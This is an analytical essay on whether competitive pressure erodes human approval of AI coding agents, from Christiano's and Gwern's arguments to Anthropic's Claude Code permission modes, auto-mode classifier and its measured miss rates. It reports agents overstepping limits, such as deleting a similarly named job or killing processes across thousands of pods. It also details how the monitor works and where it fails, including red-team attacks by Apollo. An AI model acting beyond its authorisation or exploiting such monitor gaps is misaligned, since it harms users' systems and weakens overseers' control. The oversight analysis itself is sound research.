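# Do AI Agents Lose Human Oversight Under Competition? The Evidence from Deployment Since 2024

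## The prediction that AI under human approval will be outcompeted

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button on a web page. It checks the result of each action before choosing the next. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does no damage until somebody follows it, an agent can delete a company's database on its own. The simplest protection is to keep a human in the loop, which means an action waits until a person approves it.

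An old objection to requiring human approval, known as the competitiveness objection, is that AI that acts without approval will outcompete AI that needs it, so the requirement will not last. Waiting for a person takes time, and the person costs money. A company that drops the approval gets more work out of the same AI, and its careful rivals must then follow or lose business.

For years people could only debate this prediction in theory, because the agents it describes did not exist. Since 2024, companies have sold agents that write software and operate computers, and customers decide how much human approval to require.

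### How a coding agent works

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a fault in a login page. The agent reads the relevant files and then issues a series of commands to search the code, install a software package, run the tests and so on. In a cautious setting, the agent stops before any command or edit that could change something and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or reject that one step.

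Auto-approve is any setting that lets actions go ahead without a permission prompt. Other protections may remain. The agent may run in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach so that a bad command does less harm. A machine reviewer, a separate AI model, may allow or block each action in the person's place. In bypass mode, the most permissive kind of auto-approve, neither a person nor a machine checks actions first.

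An agent's code usually goes through another check before it is released. Programmers who share a codebase normally add to it through pull requests, which are proposed changes held for automated tests and for review, traditionally by a colleague. Once a change passes, somebody merges it into the shared code that the company will later release to customers. A person can therefore block individual commands while the agent is working, or reject all of its work at the pull request. A background agent works unattended and returns a finished result, so only the pull request check remains.

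### Act-based and approval-directed agents

The objection took shape partly as a reply to Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend). Christiano wanted an alternative to machines that pursue their own goals. He coined the term "act-based agent" for an AI that has no long-run goal and serves its user's short-term preferences about each action. He meant the preferences the user would have after careful thought, which may differ from their first instinct, just as a chess player may settle on a different move after an hour's analysis.

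In an example on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, a user tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. A goal-directed machine would try to make every car pink. An act-based agent takes the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted but would reject a plan with huge side effects, and the agent should learn from such rejections to avoid such side effects.

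The approval-directed agent is a more exact version of the idea. Christiano describes it in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* using a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The procedure is easy to specify given a system that can assign probabilities to plain sentences. For each action, the program estimates the score from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

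Hugh, the human overseer, has little to do because Arthur, the AI, works from a prediction of Hugh's ratings. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than any real overseer could, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants, about decisions that Arthur makes billions of times a second. Christiano needs all this because, as he acknowledges, an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur plays chess, for example, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be good moves.

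The AI would still sometimes consult the human. Christiano describes one of his own programs, which had to choose between two methods. He could have labelled some examples by hand and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could then decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more labels. Where the stakes are high, he would have Arthur occasionally consult the real Hugh even when Arthur already knows the answer. An agent that does this will also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

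An approval-directed agent is different from an agent with a human in the loop. A coding agent on auto-approve could still be approval-directed if it runs only the commands its user would have allowed. When users switch off permission prompts, that is evidence against human-in-the-loop approval lasting, but it is little evidence against Christiano's design. Most of what companies have published since 2024 concerns approval that people actually gave, because companies can count it.

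### The objection and the 1% condition

One of Christiano's three main worries about the design was whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. He called himself cautiously optimistic. Another commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment, was less optimistic. The two discussed the question in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, a post of 8 May 2013 about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

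The critic granted that act-based agents could succeed with fewer solved philosophical problems than other designs, but argued that they would then have to compete with fully autonomous AI. Their dependence on humans would probably cause a serious weakness in at least one important area, such as general speed, creativity, warfare, coordination, self-improvement or space travel. Any one such weakness could make them lose in the long run, even if they were perfectly safe.

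The critic expected some autonomous competitors to be designed differently from the start, and others to be act-based agents whose owners or users had taken too little care and let them drift into full autonomy. The second route requires only a user who is tired of being asked for approval, and it is much closer to what a coding agent's settings menu makes possible.

Christiano replied that he saw no reason why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage against an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for results. He conceded that agents that only imitate humans would be at such a disadvantage. Ideally, developers would collect or synthesise the human judgements in advance, so that the agent could run without live feedback. He thought this was plausible but wasn't sure it was possible. He also doubted that it was necessary, provided that people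 could tolerate an overhead from oversight of under 1%.

The oversight overhead is the share of a task's total time or cost that goes on human checking. How strict is a limit of 1%? Suppose that a person checks a fraction p of the agent's actions, and that a check takes k times as long as the action itself. For every unit of time the agent spends acting, the person spends pk units checking, so the overhead is

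h = pk / (1 + pk)

and it stays below 1% only while pk is below 1/99. Say an agent takes ten seconds to work out and run a command, and a user takes ten seconds to read the prompt and answer it. Then k is 1. An agent that asks every time has an overhead of 50%. To satisfy Christiano's condition, it could ask about one command in a hundred. An agent that predicts approval and rarely asks might manage that. Permission prompts in their strictest form never could, so their disappearance would not contradict anything Christiano said.

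The figure appeared in a forum comment without any calculation. In a separate discussion, Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked promising only because it was less mature and had received less criticism. Dai estimated that it had been discussed online at most a tenth as much as the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main alternative at the time.

### Gwern's economic argument

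Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest economic case for this prediction. A tool AI works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. The standard example, from Holden Karnofsky, is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who is free to ignore it. An agent AI does the same calculation and then carries out the top-scoring action itself. Karnofsky thought tools could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than agents. Branwen thinks a world of tool AIs is unstable, partly because agents learn better, which is a technical argument about training that has little to do with approval, and partly because agents are worth more money.

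On this view, AIs that act without human approval are worth more because nobody wants advice for its own sake. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and a trader would rather have the profit than a tip that expires in microseconds. Keeping a human between the AI and the result adds delay and expense. As the AI improves, the benefit of removing the human grows, and at some point it becomes worthwhile to replace a person with an AI that is worse in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

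Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Over the late 1990s and early 2000s, the humans handed over most of the play and contributed by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. The human's role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. In roughly a decade, human involvement went from helping the team to hurting it, mostly for reasons other than speed.

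Chess is a favorable example for the argument, though, because a lost game harms nobody and everyone agrees on who won. Gwern's aviation example fits less well. Human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and Gwern doubts that a pilot watching over an autopilot makes a flight any safer, yet airlines still put pilots in the cockpit. If those pilots add expense but no safety, as Gwern suspects, then regulation or passengers' fears have outweighed the economic pressure to remove them for a very long time.

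The US Air Force relied on military drones so heavily that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them. Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading the remaining overseers to rubber-stamp decisions. The approval procedure would then stay the same without providing real oversight, and records of who approved what would not reveal the change.

Gwern accepts that the adoption of agents may be slowed or stopped by unusual situations, law, fear of rare disasters, or worry that a whole fleet of machines might fail in the same way at once, "but the pressure will always be there". This argument is nearly impossible to refute, because even if an approval step lasted twenty years, a defender could say it would still be dropped eventually. A testable version needs a deadline. For coding agents a short one seems fair, because customers can change tools far more easily than an airline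 can change its cockpit. If requiring approval is a large disadvantage, the companies that insist on it should start losing users within a few years at most.

### How much speed the human costs

The arithmetic behind Gwern's argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. Let a task take one unit of time in total, and let human checking take a share h of it. Without the checking the task takes 1 − h. The work therefore speeds up by a factor of at most

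1 / (1 − h)

Gwern also applies the law to the case where the checking stays and everything else becomes infinitely fast. The task still takes a fraction h of its original time, so it can never run more than 1/h times as fast as before. In Gwern's trading example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a high-frequency trading algorithm, so the algorithm can at most double its present speed while the overseer remains. The two formulas give the same answer only when h is 50%.

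| Share of time spent on human checking (h) | Checking in an eight-hour task | Speed-up from removing it, 1/(1 − h) | Limit on speed-up if it stays, 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 minutes | 1.01 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 48 minutes | 1.11 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 times | 2 times |

(Gwern puts the gain from eliminating a 10% step at no more than 10%. The exact bound is 11%.)

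Losing 1% of its speed to human approval has little effect on a company or its customers, but losing half would put the company in trouble, and would put a high-frequency trading firm out of business. Gwern is therefore not surprised by the collapse of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up ruinous losses in 2012 before its staff could stop it. No firm in that business could keep many humans in the loop and stay profitable, so nobody was well placed to step in when the software went wrong.

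On these numbers, Christiano and Gwern differ mainly in the value of h they assume. But h rises if the AI gets faster and the checker does not. If the AI doing the eight-hour task becomes a hundred times faster and checking still takes five minutes, the AI's part takes a little under five minutes. Checking then takes about half of the total time, and removing it would roughly double the speed. The same check that met the 1% condition now adds as much overhead as in Gwern's trading example. To stay under 1%, human time per task must shrink as fast as machine time does. An approval-directed agent might achieve this by asking less and less often, but a person who reads every line of the output cannot keep up.

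Checking an agent's work also costs money. Suppose an agent works for an hour, using $2 of computing, and an engineer then spends five minutes, worth $10, checking the result. Removing the check would cut the time per task by 8% and the cost by 83%. A company short of money would therefore have a much stronger reason to remove it than a company short of time.

The time an agent spends waiting for an answer counts towards h, so a prompt that takes ten seconds to answer can add an hour if the user has gone to lunch. Running several agents in parallel loosens the bound in practice, because one can work while another waits, but only until there are more agents than the user can keep up with.

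The formula also omits the mistakes that checking prevents. If dropping the check leads to mistakes that take a share c of the original time to repair, the speed-up falls to 1/(1 − h + c), and dropping it saves time only when c is smaller than h. Quick checks that prevent mistakes that are slow to repair should therefore survive even in a highly competitive market, as long as the company that drops the check also bears the consequences. A check can also limit what the AI is able to do. Christiano has described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no human can follow. The overseer can approve it blindly or refuse. A policy of refusing permanently rules out a whole range of things the AI could have done, however quickly the overseer responds.

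The effect of a 1% loss also depends on the type of contest. If each round's output feeds the next, a 1% edge compounds, and after about seventy rounds the autonomous side produces twice as much as the side under human approval. The LessWrong critic had this kind of contest in mind, over the very long run. The market for coding agents does not obviously work this way, since a user who finishes a task 1% sooner does not get a better agent for the next one.

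### A human who only checks

K. Eric Drexler proposed a different model of advanced AI, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each perform a bounded task and none needs to be an agent with its own aims. A summary posted under *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adds that there may still be pressures towards agents. One participant in a discussion of Drexler's model described such a pressure, predicting that some companies will appoint AI chief executives and beat their competitors, and that soon every company will have one.

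The same participant did not think this very important. They argued that a human in the loop need not slow everything down hugely, because the AI adviser does most of the thinking and the human only has to check that the advice makes sense, perhaps with help from other AI services. This amounts to claiming that h in the formula is small and can stay small, because checking a plan is much less work than making one.

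Another participant answered that a human who does so little is in the loop in name only, because the AI acts on its own while a person stands ready to stop it. The participant compared the AI to a chief executive and the humans to a board of directors. Someone replied that people have significant control over chief executives today, certainly more than they would have over a superintelligent machine pursuing a long-term goal.

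Both have a point, but they are talking about different powers. A board rarely approves individual decisions, but it can dismiss the executive and it reads the annual results. Whether an AI that answers to such a board is "under human approval" depends on whether approval means signing off on each decision or being able to review the AI's results and dismiss it.

### Four forms of oversight

Forms of human oversight differ in when the person steps in. With a permission prompt, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. Work stops until the person answers, so the time spent waiting grows with the number of actions. Under the formula, this form of oversight is at the greatest disadvantage.

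A person who watches an agent work and can interrupt it adds nothing to its running time, because the agent does not wait for them. But the person has to keep paying attention. One person can follow one agent at a readable pace, but not twenty agents or one that works through the night.

People review the finished result once per task (for code, at the pull request). A single review can cover hundreds of commands, so it takes much less time than approving each one separately. But if agents produce ten times as much code, reviewers have ten times as much to read, and finished work piles up.

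The ability to undo a result comes last. Programmers can return to earlier versions of their code, and companies keep backups of their data. Keeping these copies takes very little effort, and restoring them is often quick. Undoing fails for actions that reach outside the company's own systems, such as sending a payment or an email, and for deletions that also destroy the backup.

The competitiveness objection has different consequences for each.

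| Form of oversight | What should happen if the objection is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | It goes first and almost everywhere, soonest among heavy users and in the most crowded markets | Heavy users keep permission prompts for years although they could switch them off, or a vendor adds prompts and loses no business |
| Interrupting | The stop button stays, but people watch less as agents get faster and more numerous | People go on stopping agents at useful moments even as the agents work longer alone |
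| Reviewing the finished result | It outlasts approval of each action, then thins out or passes to machine reviewers once output outgrows the reviewers | Companies whose agents write most of their code still have people read it before the merge, and keep pace with rivals that do not |
| Being able to undo | It stays and may grow, because it lets people drop the slower checks | Little: a company can keep this power without losing speed, so its survival says nothing either way |

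Given the last row, a company's claim that humans remain in control because every change is reversible can be true without being evidence against the objection. Nothing in the objection implies that reversibility would disappear. Relevant evidence would be people keeping an expensive form of oversight after competitors have dropped it.

A team can also switch from one form of approval to another without giving up human oversight. If it turns off permission prompts inside a sandbox and reads each pull request carefully, it no longer approves each action but still approves the result. The objection is then right about approval of each action and, so far, wrong about approval of the result (the third row of the table). If the team stops reading the pull requests a year later, the objection becomes much stronger.

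### Other reasons why approval might disappear

Even if permission prompts disappeared everywhere, that would not show that competition removed them. For competition to be the cause, someone must have lost customers, money or position by keeping the prompts, or feared that they would. A fair test has to rule out several other explanations for the same decline.

The most ordinary explanation is annoyance. People who have approved a hundred prompts in a row stop reading them, and then they may as well turn them off. This would happen even if there were only one vendor. The LessWrong critic described this same drift into autonomy through careless users, so it supports half of the old worry without involving competition. To distinguish annoyance from competition, one would look at vendors' stated reasons and at whether they loosened their defaults soon after a rival did or after their own data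 showed users approving nearly everything.

Users may instead be checking agents less because the agents have improved. If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as last year's model, a check catches a tenth as many, and a sensible user would check less even without competitors. If this explanation is right, people should reduce checks in step with the error rate and increase them again after a bad failure. Under strong competitive pressure, they would reduce checks before the evidence justified it and find it hard to restore them.

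Users may also drop human approval because a sandbox or a machine reviewer does the job as well at lower cost. The prediction would then hold only in a weaker form, because cost would still have driven the change, but competition would not have forced people to accept less safety, which was the alarming part. Whether the replacement is as safe has to be measured, and the company that sells it has an interest in the result.

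Some jobs leave no time for human approval. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, points out that driverless vehicles must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and cannot consult a human controller first. A carmaker would have to build the car that way even if it had no competitors. A coding agent, however, can nearly always wait ten seconds for an answer, so when users let it proceed without approval, they have made a choice that needs explaining.

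Finally, the average job can get less human approval because the mix of work has changed, even if people's standards have not. This happens if people hand agents more small, harmless jobs while approving risky ones as much as before. An overall auto-approve rate cannot distinguish this shift from looser standards. Researchers can separate the two by breaking the rate down by the risk of the action, or by comparing the same users on the same kind of task over time.

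## Permission prompts in Claude Code, from asking every time to automatic approval

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked new users for permission before every file edit and nearly every command. By the end of September, it hardly ever asked new users for permission. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published a good deal of data on the change, but it stands to earn more when customers leave the agent running for longer, so its figures need some scrutiny.

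Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), called the old default "purposefully conservative", but under that default users could not start a large task and walk away.

### The six permission modes

Claude Code has six permission modes, and users can switch between most of them mid-session with a keystroke. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's guide, sorts them by who approves each action.

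| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (the old default) | Reading files and other read-only actions | The user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder | The user |
| Plan | Reading and exploring. Claude writes a plan and may not edit until the user approves it | The user approves the plan, and a classifier normally reviews the commands used for exploring |
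| Auto (the new default) | Reading files, and edits inside the project folder | A classifier |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus anything the user has listed in advance | Nobody: Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody |

The classifier in auto mode is a machine reviewer. Users can also add their own rules to any mode. An allow rule lets a given command run without a prompt, though it changes nothing in bypass mode, where commands run anyway. An ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command even in bypass mode.

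Some of the modes are looser or stricter than their names suggest. Aleinikov points out that plan mode is not a sandbox. If a user starts a terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code still tells Claude not to edit during planning but does not enforce this. Bypass mode still shows a prompt before commands such as one that deletes the user's home directory. Anthropic later added a setting, CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS, that lets users turn off even that prompt.

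### What users did while prompts were the default

Five weeks before it released auto mode, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how much freedom people were already giving the agent. Researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own agents. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API they could see only separate tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

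New users (fewer than 50 sessions) ran Claude on full auto-approve about 20% of the time. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Auto mode did not exist yet, so its classifier checked none of these actions.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust, but there are more mundane explanations. Everyone started with prompts because that was the default, so part of the rise comes from people switching to the setting they would have chosen on the first day, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are not simply typical newcomers with more experience. More cautious users may have given up on the agent or used it less.

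Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The researchers interpret this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Only some of these interruptions seem to have been oversight. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is consistent with oversight. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and another 7% because the user had already had enough help. Stopping a frozen program is not much of a safety check. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input in any permission mode. Still, the rise from 5% to 9% suggests that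 at least some of the people who turned off the prompts kept monitoring Claude's work.

Most turns did not get longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the user base was doubling and people were returning from holiday. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, saw it rise again in the same data after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

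The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused the increase. Data from its own staff fits the explanation that the models improved better than this trend does. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

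In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on the API, Claude classified 73% as appearing to have a human in the loop in some way. This is an upper bound, because a check by hand found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported a human where there was none, for example when the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Having a human in the loop "in some way" is also a much looser standard than having a person approve the action before it happens. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. One reason the study offers is that harder tasks have more steps to approve.

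Claude also paused to ask its users questions more often than they interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The study treats these pauses as an important kind of oversight, but according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

### How the auto mode classifier works

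*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account dated 25 March 2026, reports that users were approving 93% of permission prompts. The company was worried about approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after too many of them. Users who were tired of the prompts could work in a sandbox, which was safe, but they had to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needed the network broke the isolation. They could also use bypass mode, which took no effort but gave no protection.

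In auto mode, many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules and allows a fixed list of harmless tools, such as file reading and search. It then allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks the remaining actions before they run. These are most shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launching of further agents.

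Allow rules could have undermined this. Many users had given permission to run any Python script, and a Python script can do practically anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules until the user leaves it, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one project's tests.

The classifier makes up to two passes. On the first, it outputs only a yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions clear this pass and run. If the classifier flags an action, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and often allows the action.

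The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. The agent therefore cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision by claiming that the user implicitly agreed, and an attacker cannot reach the classifier directly by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A separate scanner checks such material and attaches a warning for the agent. The removal also leaves the classifier without some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

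Approval depends on whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether it would help with the task. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

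The default list of blocked actions had more than twenty rules in March and has grown a good deal since. It covers deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending secrets to outside services, releasing code to customers and launching another agent in bypass mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in one case the classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The classifier also stopped deletions Claude had queued, which would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.

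Some of the classifier's default rules protect later human review by blocking Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or disabling the automated tests. But Anthropic has loosened a related rule. In March, the block list included pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, the default allowed pushes to any branch of the project, including the main one, with exceptions for dangerous content and for branches whose names mark them as release targets. A direct push adds code without a pull request, so a team that relies on review has to forbid direct pushes on its own code server.

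When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can also clear many blocks in conversation, but they have to be specific. For example, telling Claude "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) changes nothing unless the user names the branch. Users can set restrictions in conversation too. An instruction not to push stays in force until the user lifts it, but it can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

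Claude Code can hand control back only if someone is there to take it. In March, it ended unattended runs that reached the limit on blocked actions. By November, it refused the action and let the run continue. Since 23 September, according to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer to the prompt before a catastrophic deletion, then refuses the command if nobody responds. This is safer than running the command without an answer, and the agent keeps working whether or not anyone responds.

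### How often the classifier was wrong

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out without permission. The third and most informative set contained 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had asked. The classifier let 17% of them through, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

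Much of that 17% miss rate comes from Anthropic's decision to accept more misses in return for fewer unnecessary blocks. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the same cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about twenty times the rate of the two passes together. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to overwrite shared history.

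Anthropic said auto mode was a clear improvement for people in bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every prompt. It later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to improve the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo tested it again with new attacks. Across the old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had built the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither rate is an estimate of how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

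### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and advised customers to use it in isolated environments. It opened the feature to Max subscribers on 16 April and to Pro subscribers in the week of 18 May, then made it generally available on 10 July.

Anthropic loosened some permissions that spring and summer but tightened others. In early June, it added prompts before Claude could write certain files that run code automatically, such as those a terminal loads when it starts. The prompts appeared even in the mode that otherwise accepts all edits.

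Meanwhile, many users were turning off permission prompts themselves. As of June, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as blanket permission for Python. The share with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Gusto, a customer, told Anthropic it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

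Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August. *PSA* (Hall, 2026), an article on the technology site 9to5Mac, reported that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also stopped charging those subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses. Until then, they had paid extra to use the classifier but not to use the riskier bypass mode.

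Anthropic automatically switched only the users who had never chosen a default mode, and these were the users still getting permission prompts. It kept any default that users had set themselves, including bypass mode, although it might ask them once whether they wanted to change it. Many of the switched users had broad allow rules, and for them auto mode added a check on commands that nobody had been checking. For those who had no such rules and read their prompts, it replaced their own judgement with the classifier's.

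Enterprise customers, and those who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider, kept Manual mode at first so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic's August announcement still describes auto mode as optional for them, but that is out of date. According to its changelog, Anthropic made auto mode the default for sessions through outside cloud providers on 25 September, and for sessions on every plan and provider on 28 September. It had largely ended the classifier charges for enterprise, API and cloud customers on 19 September. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide checked against the 12 November version, confirms the new default and lists the exceptions.

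Sessions still start in Manual mode by default for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Runs that a script launches with no person present also start in Manual mode by default, and Claude Code refuses anything that would need approval. At the end of September, Anthropic let some of these unattended runs start in auto mode, but it reversed that in a later version. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole company.

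On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. The company says it tested the system internally and with outside specialists, but it published safety figures only for Claude Code. This gap matters because Anthropic warned in its own February study that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run, test and review code before release. People cannot check an email in these ways once an agent has sent it.

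### The test with 1,053 people

The case for the new default rests on the claim that permission prompts no longer protected anyone. By August, users were approving 97% of them, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Finding out whether users read the prompts requires testing them with a command they should refuse.

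Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company for a project they knew as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

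The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, given the same set of commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that the testers had stopped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

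Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have been only slightly safer than using the classifier alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%. The share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, and users would have had to answer a prompt for every command.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue does not explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may not have been reading the commands from the outset, or they may have read them and failed to see the danger.

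These testers had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs, there was no database to lose, and they presumably wanted to finish the job and get paid. Programmers guarding their own company's systems would have more at stake and would know things a hired tester could not, such as which server holds the customers' data. But the testers knew somebody was watching, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real programmers would need to be about six and a half times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier. Some surely are, though the average does not show this.

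The other weakness is that the result counts only one kind of error, approving a harmful command. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. Anthropic's March tests suggest that the classifier does not get its score by blocking indiscriminately, but they used an earlier version and a different set of actions. Anthropic also commissioned the study, ran the classifier on the commands and published the result in the post that announced the new default. An independent study of programmers working on their own projects would provide better evidence than repeating this one with another thousand paid testers.

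Even with these reservations, the gap is large enough to be good evidence that a typical person clicking through prompts provides very little protection. It is much weaker evidence about people who read the prompts carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged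 auto mode sessions. There was also a gap at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often each mode's sessions were flagged, so they don't show which mode leads to serious harm more often. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Auto mode has the lower rate of serious harm only if its sessions are flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

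Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic had told them not to rely on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, the manual group did more work where a mistake could delete a live database, and would have had more serious accidents even if both kinds of review were equally good. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random, or at least compare similar tasks. The published figures of 6.3% and 2.4% are consistent with the tester study but add little to it.

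### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands.

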